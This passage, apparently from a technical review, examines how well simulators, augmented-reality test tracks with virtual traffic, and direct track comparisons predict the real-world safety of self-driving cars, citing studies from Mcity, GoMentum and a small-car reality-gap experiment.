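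Delays can matter as much as grip. In the step-by-step example, the software detected the other car after one step of 0.15 seconds. If it had braked at once, the smallest gap would have been 1.7 metres instead of 17 centimetres. The time to collision would have stayed at about three quarters of a second, so the car would have passed Sorokin and colleagues' rule instead of failing it. Among the 179 studies that tried to reduce the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues found only two that modelled the timing of the car's computer.

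### Errors in other road users

A simulated driver who keeps a constant speed, as in Liu and colleagues' cut-ins, can change the result of a test. Suppose worn brakes limit the test car to 4.5 m/s². It needs 11.1 metres to match the other car's speed and hits it. If the other driver accelerates at 1 m/s², the test car needs only 9.1 metres and avoids the crash. Simulated drivers who never react can therefore produce crashes that a real driver would have prevented, and weak brakes can go unnoticed if the simulated driver always makes room.

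Ali says GM models how drivers and pedestrians react to the car's decisions and continuously compares simulated with real performance, but he gives no error figures. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) describes GM tests in Michigan in which hundreds of volunteers sat in real cars surrounded by a virtual world while engineers recorded their eye movements and stress. Some played Candy Crush until the car alerted them to look back at the road. These tests measure how well the person inside the car takes over, but GM can learn little from them about how people in other cars behave.

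A simulated scene sometimes contains less traffic than the tester requested. CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it managed to place, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*. A car could therefore pass a test meant for a busy street when the simulated street was half empty.

### Scenarios that never happen, and ones nobody modelled

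A simulator will run any combination of parameter values, including absurd ones. At one corner of Huang and colleagues' grid, a car cuts in one metre ahead while the test car closes on it at 30 m/s. To avoid a crash, the test car would have to brake at 450 m/s², about 46 times the acceleration of gravity. The number of failures across such a grid is a poor measure of safety unless each combination is weighted by how often it occurs in traffic.

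Unrealistic cases can still be useful for finding faults. Snyder describes a GM tool, SHIFT3D, that gradually distorts the shape of an ordinary car until the perception software has trouble detecting it. He reports that retraining the software on these distorted cars cut near-miss collisions by more than 30%, which is evidence that the tool improves training but doesn't show how often the software would have trouble detecting a real car.

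Omissions are harder to deal with because they don't show up in the results. Snyder mentions a power cut in San Francisco that disabled traffic lights and left driverless cars in situations they had never encountered. A million passes in scenarios with working lights would not have revealed this problem. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that tests which share a modelling error don't count as independent evidence, so a million passes may be much weaker evidence than a million independent tests would be.

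### When simulators disagree

Testers can look for modelling errors by running the same scenarios in two simulators. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) did this with a pedestrian-detection system and two commercial products, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Identical scenarios led to different safety violations in the two simulators, and the cars and pedestrians moved differently.

In their lane-keeping tests, Sorokin and colleagues counted a failure whenever the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. On average, 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator recurred in the others. Searching in two simulators at once raised this to 70%, but the best pair depended on the system. With BeamNG and Donkey together, 99% of the failures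 recurred for a network called DAVE-2 and 25% for TCP.

In later experiments, Sorokin and colleagues compared simple with detailed simulators across 592 scenarios. The simulators agreed on whether the car passed or failed in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion-planning system for motorway driving. Nearly all of these matches were passes. Both simulators recorded a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, so when the car failed in one simulator, it failed in the other less than a tenth of the time. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that the simple simulators missed failures more often than they produced false ones, although the paper's precision and recall figures imply the reverse. Many of the scenarios came from a search for failures, so the percentages don't describe ordinary traffic.

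A simulator can match road results at a high rate and still be useless for finding failures. If a car fails 5% of scenarios on the road, a simulator in which it always passes will match the road result in 95% of them and miss every failure.

Agreement between simulators is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share the same mistake, such as brakes that respond instantly. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a failure found in several simulators may still not occur with a real car. Such failures are still a sensible place for engineers to start looking.

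### When one simulator disagrees with itself

Driving simulators often produce different results from the same inputs. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) repeated scenarios with cars and pedestrians in CARLA and found road users up to 59 centimetres from their average position. The paper treats a deviation of up to one centimetre as acceptable in a city. CARLA stayed within that limit only when the computer was at most 75% busy and the run ended at the first collision. If a car fails a test by coming within a metre of a pedestrian, a deviation of 59 centimetres can easily change the result.

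Estimates of the share of tests that are unstable vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found 1% to 5%, depending on what counted as a failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a paper about testing web software, cites a study in which a third of CARLA scenarios were potentially unstable. The share probably depends on the simulator and on how many scenarios are close to the pass mark. In Sorokin and colleagues' preliminary lane-keeping runs, each system drove 16 fairly easy roads ten times in every simulator and never failed.

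*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), which tested a small mobile robot, lists several causes of the variation: rounding in the physics calculations, the order in which the computer handles events, changes in how long the neural network takes, and delays in messages between programs. Real cars never repeat a run exactly either, but variation from a busy computer is no substitute for the variation of real roads and drivers.

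Repeating a test helps, but it may take many runs to reveal a failure. If a car fails a scenario in one run out of ten, three runs have only a 27% chance of showing a failure, and it takes 29 runs to reach a 95% chance. The 2022 test-selection paper discarded its unstable tests, those that sometimes passed and sometimes failed. This makes the dataset more consistent, but it may remove scenarios that the car can barely handle.

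### Rebuilt scenes and learned world models

Artists and engineers used to build most virtual streets by hand. Newer tools reconstruct real streets from recordings made by a car. One technique, Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a huge number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered view matches the recorded images. The virtual scene therefore includes the real street's shadows, shopfronts and worn lane markings.

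The match is reliable only near the path of the recording car. If the software under test swerves two metres to the left, its cameras should see the far side of a parked van, which nobody filmed, so the tool has to estimate what that side looks like. The recorded traffic also has to react to a car that wasn't there in the recording. Lambertenghi and colleagues note more generally that a good match with a recording doesn't show that the simulation stays accurate once the car leaves the recorded path.

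A learned world model generates the scene itself. NVIDIA describes a closed loop in which a driving model receives sensor data and chooses an action, a program called AlpaSim keeps track of the car, and a world model called OmniDreams generates the sensor data for what the car would see next. Waymo (2026) says its world model can produce data for several kinds of sensor at once, and shows examples that few test fleets will ever record, including a tornado and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

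Such models bring new kinds of error. Snyder reports that GM's world model can generate a snowy street without any snow in its training images. However convincing the street looks, someone has to reduce the tyres' grip separately in the vehicle model, and the lidar signals have to match the snow as well. GM said in September 2026 that it uses synthetic environments to fill gaps in its data on rare events. These are also the events for which it has the fewest real recordings to check the model against.

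Published tests of these tools fall short of what safety testing needs. Lambertenghi and colleagues found 41 studies that used generated or altered content to narrow the reality gap and 28 that reconstructed scenes or events from real-world evidence. Many of the comparisons across their whole collection measured how closely images matched or how well software detected objects in them. In response to Waymo's announcement, they call for tests of new viewpoints, other road users' reactions, consistency from one moment to the next and agreement between sensors. They also want developers to keep the data for these tests separate from the model's training data, since a model can do well on scenes it was trained on.

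### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues' mapping study, published in October 2026, began with 4,195 publications and kept 235 that measured or tried to reduce the reality gap. Of these, 179 (76%) tried to reduce it, and the other 56 only measured it. Almost all of the 235 included an evaluation, and 132 compared simulation with reality directly.

The researchers sorted the measurements into four main groups: sensor signals and perception, the driving system's behaviour, the vehicle's motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used measurements from more than one group, nine used three or more, and three used all four. Sensor and perception measures appeared in 107 studies and safety outcomes in 34. Just eight reported how often the car passed or failed, or how often the system had to hand over control.

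Measures of image quality are popular partly because they require only a set of real pictures for comparison. But an image can change the verdict only if it changes what the software detects and the car then brakes or steers differently enough to cross the pass mark. Suppose two simulators run the wet-road cut-in for a car whose brakes respond 0.3 seconds late. One has near-photographic images but omits the delay, while the other has crude images but includes it. The first would score higher on image quality, but only the second would show the crash, provided the software still recognizes the car ahead. To catch such an error, a study would need to measure the images, the driving and the verdict together. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not tell how many of the 61 studies had traced an error from the images through the driving to the verdict.

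The mapping covers peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it leaves out unpublished checks by companies such as GM. It also counts publications without grading their quality.

To find out whether simulated and real verdicts agree, testers have to repeat simulated scenarios with a real car, including cases near the pass mark. They have to count false confidence (the car passes only in simulation) separately from false alarms (it fails only in simulation). Outsiders can seldom check such comparisons, because 188 of the 235 studies reported no public code, data or other material.

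## Test tracks with virtual traffic: how they work and what they leave out

An augmented-reality (AR) track tests a car with its real tyres, brakes and computer, which a simulator has to model, but the traffic is still simulated. The University of Michigan has run such a system since June 2017 at Mcity, a 32-acre mock town in Ann Arbor with about five lane-miles of road. Two of its builders, Henry Liu and Yiheng Feng, explain how it works in IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality* (2019).

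### The loop between car and simulator

The test car broadcasts its position, speed, acceleration and heading ten times a second over a short-range radio link similar to Wi-Fi. Roadside units pass these messages to a computer running a traffic simulator with a digital copy of the track. The simulator places a virtual twin of the test car at the matching point on that copy, and nearby virtual cars respond to the twin as they would to any other car.

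The simulator then sends the position and speed of every virtual vehicle back through the roadside units, also ten times a second. The test car's software treats these vehicles as traffic and brakes or steers to avoid them. When the real car slows down on an empty road, it reports the change in its next message, and the loop starts again. The simulator also copies the state of the track's traffic lights, so real and virtual cars obey the same signals.

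To stage a cut-in, the tester chooses a trigger point. When the test car passes it, the simulator creates a virtual vehicle with a set speed and path. *Development of an Augmented Reality Environment for Connected and Automated Vehicle Testing* (Liu and Feng, 2019) gives repeatability as the main advantage of such triggers.

### Delays and position errors

Liu and Feng measured how long messages took to travel from the simulator to a radio on the track and back. The round trip averaged 31 milliseconds with one virtual vehicle and 102 milliseconds with 100. With 50 vehicles, about 92% of messages made the trip in under 100 milliseconds, but with 100 vehicles only 74% did, and more messages were lost. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 0.9 metres in 31 milliseconds and 3.1 metres in 102.

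In the wet-road cut-in from earlier sections, the gap closes at 10 m/s, and prompt braking leaves 1.7 metres to spare. If the virtual car's data arrive 0.1 seconds late, the margin shrinks to 0.7 metres. If the virtual car also starts its manoeuvre just after a message has gone out, waiting for the next message may add almost another 0.1 seconds, enough for the two cars to collide. This collision would be a false alarm, because the test equipment causes the delay.

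Skipping perception can cause the opposite error, making the test car seem to react faster than it would on the road. Real sensors and detection software also take time to detect another car. If they need 0.3 seconds and the track test replaces them with a 0.1-second radio delay, the test car gets the information 0.2 seconds too early. A tester therefore has to measure both delays before trusting a narrow pass or failure.

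The simulator also needs the real car's position. Liu and Feng's test car carried a satellite positioning system accurate to about 2 centimetres, but the messages to the simulator took the position from a less accurate receiver in the car's radio unit. While the car was braking, its position in the simulator differed noticeably from the one this receiver gave, mainly because the simulator's road map, drawn from Google Earth, didn't match the real road. When the car stood still, its reported position drifted for about a second, so the software had to hold the virtual twin in place. An error of half a metre hardly matters when one car follows another at 40 metres, but it can easily change the result of a test with a margin of 0.7 metres.

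Liu and Feng (2019) report in *Mcity Augmented Reality Testing Environment Development* that the team later rebuilt the simulated roads from a high-definition map made with survey data from the test car. The new map also let the car choose its route, which had been fixed in the earlier system.

### Object lists and altered sensor data

In the original Mcity design, the test car's planning software works from a ready-made list of virtual vehicles sent to the car. This tests the car's decisions and how well its steering and brakes carry them out, but it bypasses perception. The IEEE Spectrum article says the car can't distinguish simulated vehicles from real ones. That applies only to the software that reads the list, since a camera on the car would record an empty road where the virtual vehicles are supposed to be.

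The second design inserts virtual objects into the sensor data, so the detection software has to find them. *Development of an Integrated Augmented Reality Testing Environment* (Liu, 2023) describes how this works for a camera. The system calculates where a virtual car would be relative to the test car, then where it would appear in the camera's view. It draws the virtual car there, adjusts the lighting to match the scene and blends the drawing into the real image. It can also add rain, snow or fog.

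Lidar data need a different procedure. *An Augmented Reality-Based Proving Ground Vehicle-in-the-Loop Test Platform* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes one for a system developed in China. The software finds free space in the real lidar measurements, places a virtual obstacle there and calculates which laser points it would reflect. It then deletes the real points that the obstacle would have hidden. Otherwise, the lidar would appear to measure the road through the virtual obstacle.

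If the detection software often overlooks dark cars at dusk, a test with an object list won't reveal the fault, because the test car brakes for a virtual dark car every time. A test with altered camera images can reveal it, because the software may overlook the virtual car as it would a real one. This works only if the drawn car resembles a real dark car closely enough. Although the background still comes from real sensors, the drawn car brings back part of the reality gap that using a real vehicle was supposed to remove.

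Altering sensor data is also harder. The tester has to insert the object into the data from every sensor the software relies on, at the same place and time. If the camera shows a car and the radar shows an empty lane, the software may dismiss the car as an error. Liu, Xiang and colleagues report a delay of about 100 milliseconds between taking in a camera image and delivering the altered one. They tested emergency braking at 75 km/h, a speed at which the car travels about 2.1 metres during the delay.

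A cheaper compromise is to keep the object list but add typical measurement errors to it, such as those of a radar. This can show whether the planner handles a car whose reported position jumps about, but not whether the sensor would have detected the car.

### The Michigan tests

The first Mcity tests were demonstrations with one car, a Lincoln MKZ Hybrid, in traffic generated by the commercial simulator VISSIM. In one, a virtual train approached a level crossing, and the car stopped and waited for it although there was no real train.

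In another scenario, a virtual car ran a red light as the test car was about to turn left on green. The test car estimated when each car would reach the point where their paths crossed, and treated a difference of less than three seconds as a threat. It stopped completely when the times were close and drove on when the other car was far enough away. These runs show that the loop between the car and the simulation works, but there were too few to establish how reliably the car would respond. The team later expanded the collection to six scenarios, including joining a roundabout, and let outside users start and stop the system.

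Liu's group then built a second system on a 4 km motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility (ACM) in Ypsilanti, Michigan. The group wanted the virtual traffic to be realistic enough to estimate a crash rate. Standard traffic simulators are poorly suited to this because their drivers are designed not to crash. When Liu tested a simple computer model of a self-driving car among the drivers of one such simulator, SUMO, the simulated car had no crashes.

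The group replaced those drivers with a model built from about 8,200 hours of recorded human driving. For each combination of speed, gap and closing speed, the model assigns a probability to every possible acceleration, then uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Small errors in the probabilities add up over a long drive, so the group adjusted the probabilities until the spread of speeds matched the recordings. The virtual drivers then changed lanes once every 4.86 km on average, compared with 4.45 km for real drivers. Among these virtual drivers, the same simple self-driving model crashed 276 times, or 5.5 times per 100,000 drives of 400 metres.

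### Accelerated evaluation

At such a rate, a real car would have to drive for a very long time before its crashes revealed anything. Accelerated evaluation makes dangerous situations more common in the test than they are in real traffic and then corrects the result. The statistical technique, called importance sampling, is also used for other rare events, as *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) notes. Each test result gets a weight:

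W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

Here x stands for everything the other vehicles do during the test, P(x) is its probability in real traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test. To estimate the crash rate, the tester adds up the weights of the tests that ended in a crash and divides by the total number of tests.

Suppose a hard cut-in happens on one lap in 10,000 in real traffic, and the tester makes it happen on one lap in 100. Cut-ins are then 100 times as common as in real traffic, so each result with a cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01. In 10,000 laps the car meets about 100 hard cut-ins. If it crashes in 20 of them, the weighted total is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 crashes, and the estimated rate in real traffic is 0.2 / 10,000, or one crash in 50,000 laps.

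A direct calculation gives the same answer, since a 20% chance of crashing in a cut-in that happens once in 10,000 laps is one crash in 50,000 laps. Without the weights, the car would appear to crash once every 500 laps. Seeing 20 crashes would take about a million laps without the extra cut-ins. Laps with no cut-in are slightly too rare in the test, so a crash on one of them counts as 0.9999 / 0.99, or about 1.01.

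The weights are correct only if the tester knows how often each hazard occurs on real roads. If hard cut-ins actually happen once in 5,000 laps, the correct weight is 0.02, and the tester has underestimated the crash rate by half. Weighting can't account for a hazard that the test never includes, because there is no result to weight. Ordinary driving has to stay in the test for the same reason. The 2025 preprint by Liu and colleagues cites a finding that over 90% of self-driving car crashes involve neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand.

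Long drives are also a problem, because a drive's weight is the product of the ratios for all its manoeuvres. If two manoeuvres each occur ten times as often as in natural traffic, the weight is 1/100. If the tester alters hundreds of manoeuvres in one drive, the weights vary enormously, and one or two crashes can dominate the estimate. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* by leaving most of the traffic natural and adding only occasional hostile manoeuvres.

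### The 2023 *Nature* study

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained a neural network to control when those manoeuvres happen. At each critical moment, the network set the probability that the most threatening virtual vehicle would make a hostile manoeuvre. They trained it only on moments when a crash was a real possibility, discarding more than 99% of the recorded time steps.

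The researchers then counted how many tests they needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence. In ordinary traffic this takes about (1.645 / 0.3)² / p tests, where p is the chance of a crash in one test. That works out at roughly 30 crashes, however rare they are. The table compares ordinary and accelerated virtual traffic:

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in accelerated traffic | Speed-up |
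|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulation, three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulation, German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| AR track, ACM motorway loop | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| AR track, Mcity streets | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

The most striking results, in the last two rows, come from a simpler test. Feng and colleagues explain that a track test with their full traffic model would still have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so they used simplified virtual drivers on both tracks. The speed-up of about 2,000 times in the motorway simulations is a better guide to what the method achieves in realistic traffic.

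Uneven weights also increased the number of tests needed in the 400-metre simulation. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the accelerated traffic as in ordinary traffic, but the number of tests fell only 2,100-fold, to 91,000. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning only that the accelerated test gives the same crash rate, on average, as the unaccelerated virtual traffic. They checked this in simulation against 234 million ordinary runs, and the rates agreed for each type of crash. This match doesn't show that the virtual traffic has the same dangers as a real road, and no weighting can correct a fault in the traffic model. The estimates also depend on the training method. One version they tried learned to avoid crashes that were hard to evaluate, and so underestimated the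 crash rate.

### Later systems

Liu and colleagues have since applied the approach to whole trips around Mcity. They first checked their virtual human drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. They then ran Autoware.Universe, the open-source driving software that had passed all 36 of their cut-in cases, for about 3,500 simulated laps. After weighting, its crash rate was one every 330 miles or so, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed a fault that nobody had planned to test for. When another car edged into a small roundabout, the software replanned its path and got stuck, but only if the cars were in a particular position relative to each other. The developers fixed it after hearing about it.

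On the AR track, the team drove a real Lincoln with the same software for several laps. In one lap, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it. The team observed several types of crash but published no crash rate from these laps. They again sent the car a list of objects, although the platform can also supply altered camera images.

Other developers are adding more real participants. In *VP-AutoTest* (2025), a person can drive either a physical car on the track or a virtual car in a digital copy of the track, surrounded by simulated traffic. A project at Mcity, funded by the US National Science Foundation and described in CPS-VO's *Mcity 2*, aims to create a fully automated AR test facility.

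### Savings in cost and danger

Without virtual traffic, a track test of a busy junction needs several real cars, often with professional drivers who have to arrive at the right moment. A mistake can wreck a car or injure someone. On an AR track, the test car can hit the same virtual pedestrian 50 times without hurting anyone. But it is still a real car moving at speed, and it can leave the road while swerving around a virtual obstacle. Liu, Xiang and colleagues fitted a second brake on the passenger side for this reason.

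Published estimates of the savings are much vaguer. Liu and Feng wrote in 2019 that AR testing could save carmakers and their suppliers millions of dollars for each vehicle platform, but gave no calculation. ClickOnDetroit's *Mcity augmented reality technology improves driverless vehicle testing* (2018) reports that, according to a Mcity white paper from the same year, AR could speed up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times and drastically cut the additional costs. Liu, Xiang and colleagues later repeated the speed-up range and put the extra cost at almost zero.

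AR alone can't produce such a speed-up, because a real car takes as long to drive a lap with virtual traffic as without it. The gain comes from choosing what the virtual traffic does, and the same method works in a simulator. At 100 km/h, the 156 laps at ACM would take a little over six hours of driving. The 10,000 laps needed with the full traffic model would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks, plus time for staff, repairs and resets.

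The equipment also costs money. The Chinese test car carried a graphics workstation and a real-time computer, powered by two generators mounted behind the car. It needed at least 800 metres of smooth, dry road. A set-up may also be hard to reuse elsewhere. *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019), which describes tests of an Audi A3 at Mcity, warns that its framework might need significant changes to work at another site.

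### What is still missing

The other drivers are simulated, and at ACM they all followed the same behaviour model and drove the same class of vehicle, so there were no lorries and no mix of timid and aggressive drivers. The model was based on recordings made only on dry roads in daylight, at speeds between 20 and 40 m/s. In *VP-AutoTest*, a person controls one of the other cars, which makes it behave more realistically, but that person knows it is a test and that nobody can get hurt.

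Testers can only partly control the weather. Rain drawn onto a camera image may cause detection errors, but it doesn't make the road slippery or scatter the lidar's laser light. Feng and colleagues varied only the moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and left weather for later work.

These tests also leave out some of the clutter that sensors pick up on real roads. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Liu and Feng point out that a tree's shadow can confuse a car's sensors and that a radar echo from a manhole cover can look like a truck. They present the lack of such clutter as a weakness of staged tests with real cars, but their own system also lacks it when it sends the car a list of objects, because the list contains no shadows or false echoes. Inserting virtual objects into real sensor data keeps the track's own clutter, but there is probably much less of it than on a city street.

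The roads on a test track hardly vary. A crash rate from the ACM loop applies to 4 km of one motorway, however many laps the car drives. Mcity has junctions, roundabouts and a short stretch of motorway, but a developer could tune its software to these without making it drive better elsewhere. Randomized traffic makes this harder, but the car still drives on the same streets.

An independent tester may be unable to use virtual traffic with a commercial car, because the car has to accept data from outside. When Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla at Mcity, they sent it no data and instead used a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a car can drive over. The Tesla had to detect them with its own sensors, and it passed all ten cases at about 20 mph. Dummies test perception better than an object list does, but filling a junction with them isn't practical.

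Finally, a virtual crash has no physical effect on the test car. A real collision could push it into the next lane, break a sensor or leave someone trapped underneath. An AR test recreating the 2023 Cruise crash could have shown whether the car would brake in time, but not whether it would drag the pedestrian, because there would have been no impact for the car to detect and no person under it.

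## The same scenario run on different routes: direct comparisons

The most direct way to check a simulated result is to repeat the scenario with a real car running the same software. Testers can then compare measurements from the two runs, such as how close the car came to another road user, and whether the car passed each time.

These two comparisons can give different results. Suppose the smallest gap in the wet-road cut-in is 1.7 metres in the simulator and 0.2 metres with the real car. The simulator is off by 1.5 metres, but both runs pass. Now suppose the simulated car has 0.1 metres to spare and the real car needs another 0.1 metres to avoid a collision. The simulator is off by only 0.2 metres, but the simulated car passes and the real one crashes.

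A fair comparison also needs the same software version and the same test cases. In their 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues reported that Autoware.Universe passed 6 of 14 kinds of scenario in simulation, and cut-ins were among its failures. In their 2026 paper, it completed all 36 cut-in cases. The software, the cases or the pass rule may have changed between the two papers, so a tester comparing the older simulation with a newer track test could mistake that change for a reality gap.

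### A hesitant pedestrian at an intersection

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used simulation to choose tests for a full-size car, then ran them at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. The car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Apollo 3.5, turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, stopped partway and then walked on. The researchers varied how long the pedestrian waited before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far the pedestrian walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long the pause lasted (1 to 3 seconds).

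They built a virtual copy of the site and simulated 1,294 combinations. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of cases. From the results they picked seven tests for the track: two failures, three marginal cases and two safe ones. "Marginal" meant that the car passed but similar settings led to failures. A motor-driven platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road, and the team completed 23 runs:

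| Test | Simulated verdict | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Unsafe | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | Unsafe | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | Marginal | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | Marginal | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | Marginal | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
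| S1 | Safe | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | Safe | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of tests predicted in simulation to fail were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Fremont and colleagues also report that 93.3% of the runs of tests that passed in simulation (14 of 15) were safe. That figure includes both clearly safe and marginal tests. For the marginal tests alone, 9 of 10 runs were safe.

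So the simulator was useful for finding real failures. Because only 2% of the simulated cases were unsafe, a team choosing track tests at random would probably have needed many more runs to see a collision. But the sample is so small that, even if all the runs were independent, the true share of predicted failures that recur on the track could be anywhere from about 25% to 91%.

False confidence is harder to rule out, because nearly all the simulated cases were passes. About 26 of the 1,294 cases were failures, and at the rate seen on the track, about 16 of those would be unsafe in reality. If just 1% of the simulated passes were unsafe in reality, the simulation would have missed about 13 dangerous cases, nearly as many as the 16 it found.

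The simulator predicted the closest distances on the track badly, with an average error of about 2.3 metres. In 17 of the 23 runs the real car kept further away than predicted, but some of the largest errors were in the other direction. In one run of M3, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy instead of the predicted 5.85. In one run of S1, which was supposed to be a safe test, the closest distance was only 29 centimetres above the 2.5-metre limit.

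The distance was also an imperfect guide to how serious a run was. The collision happened at 2.06 metres, but in another run the car came within 1.58 metres without touching the dummy. This is possible because the researchers measured from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper but only 0.95 metres from the side.

### When repeats of a track test disagree

In the five runs of M2, the closest distance ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 metres, a far wider spread than across all seven simulated tests (1.91 to 5.95 metres). A tester who had run M2 only once could have concluded that the simulator was too optimistic or far too cautious, depending on the run.

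Some of the variation came from the test equipment. The platform couldn't start automatically when the car reached a chosen point, so someone had to start it by hand after a countdown. Errors in the car's satellite positioning could also shift its starting point. To separate these differences from simulator errors, the researchers worked out when and how the dummy had actually moved in four track runs, then simulated each run again five times with those values.

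The simulated paths still differed from the real ones. The average difference, measured by matching up similar moments in two runs, was 0.9 to 1.4 in combined units of metres and seconds, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 between repeats of the same simulation. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly model the slight uphill slope. Apollo also wouldn't start from the real car's exact position, so the researchers had to move the simulated car slightly.

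The failures had different causes even within one test. In the F1 run that ended in a collision, Apollo didn't detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the other unsafe F1 run, it detected the pedestrian but kept switching between giving way and driving on. Planning errors of this kind probably explained four of the six unsafe runs. In the remaining unsafe run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The simulated and real cars can therefore both fail a test for different reasons, and engineers who fix only the simulated fault may leave another in place.

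One safe track run doesn't prove that a simulated failure was a false alarm either. Two of the four F1 runs were safe, so after a single run engineers could easily have dismissed a test that later produced a collision. If a car fails a test one time in three, as in M3, the team needs eight runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

Setting up the scenario and equipment on the track took about eight people half a day, and roughly 25 runs took another half-day. If all eight stayed throughout, each run took about two and a half person-hours, including setup. At that rate, testing every simulated case on the track once would have taken about 50 days.

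### Real road users, dummies and mixed reality

Track tests also have a reality gap. A dummy on a platform follows its programmed path, whereas a real pedestrian might step back when the car edges forward. In *Modes of Automated Driving System Scenario Testing*, Antkiewicz, Kahn and colleagues (2020) distinguished real road users from surrogates when they compared four ways of running a scenario test: on a closed course with real road users, on a closed course with surrogates such as dummies, in simulation, and in mixed reality, which combines a real car with virtual objects.

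The University of Waterloo in Canada and the motoring association AAA carried out six scenario tests for the study. The university's automated vehicle, nicknamed the UW Moose, had to deal with pedestrians, other vehicles and debris on the road. Antkiewicz and colleagues compared the four modes on eight criteria and made twelve recommendations for choosing among them. They also described several ways of mixing real and virtual data.

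According to *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021), Antkiewicz and colleagues left public roads out of the comparison because open-road testing differs enough from scenario testing to need its own method.

### Four routes with one small car

The most complete comparison of the routes so far used a small model car. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove it around indoor tracks in four ways:

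- In simulation, both the car and its sensor data were virtual.
- In what they call vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car drove on the real floor, but its software received only simulated sensor data.
- In mixed reality, the real car used its real sensors, and a computer inserted virtual obstacles into the data.
- In real driving, the car, sensors and obstacles were all real.

The car was a Donkey Car, a cheap open-source platform, fitted with a camera and a depth sensor that served as a short-range lidar. Infrared cameras around the track recorded its position 100 times a second, with an average error of less than a millimetre. In the two tests that combined a real car with virtual content, the computer used this position to update the simulated view as the car moved.

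The researchers tested two driving systems. One was DAVE-2, the neural network from the lane-keeping tests described earlier. It turns camera images directly into driving commands, and the researchers trained it on 50 laps of real driving in the laboratory. The other was a modular system that grouped lidar points into obstacles, planned a path around them and followed it.

They set up three courses. The easy course had both obstacles on straight sections in clear view. The hard course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The third course was in a different room, with narrower lane markings, no centre line and a busier background.

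The table shows how many runs failed, meaning the car hit an obstacle or left the road. The distance in brackets is the average Fréchet distance between the car's path and the path from real driving. This is roughly the furthest apart two cars would get if each followed one of the paths from start to finish and they varied their speeds to stay as close together as possible.

| System and course | Real driving | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
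|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 (0.53 m) | 0 of 5 (0.43 m) | 0 of 5 (0.27 m) |
| DAVE-2, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (3.25 m) | 5 of 5 (3.55 m) | 0 of 5 (0.30 m) |
| DAVE-2, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 (3.73 m) | Not tested | 3 of 3 (0.40 m) |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 (0.31 m) | 0 of 5 (0.32 m) | 0 of 5 (0.19 m) |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 (1.37 m) | 2 of 8 (1.49 m) | 4 of 8 (0.84 m) |
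| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 (0.37 m) | Not tested | 0 of 3 (0.15 m) |

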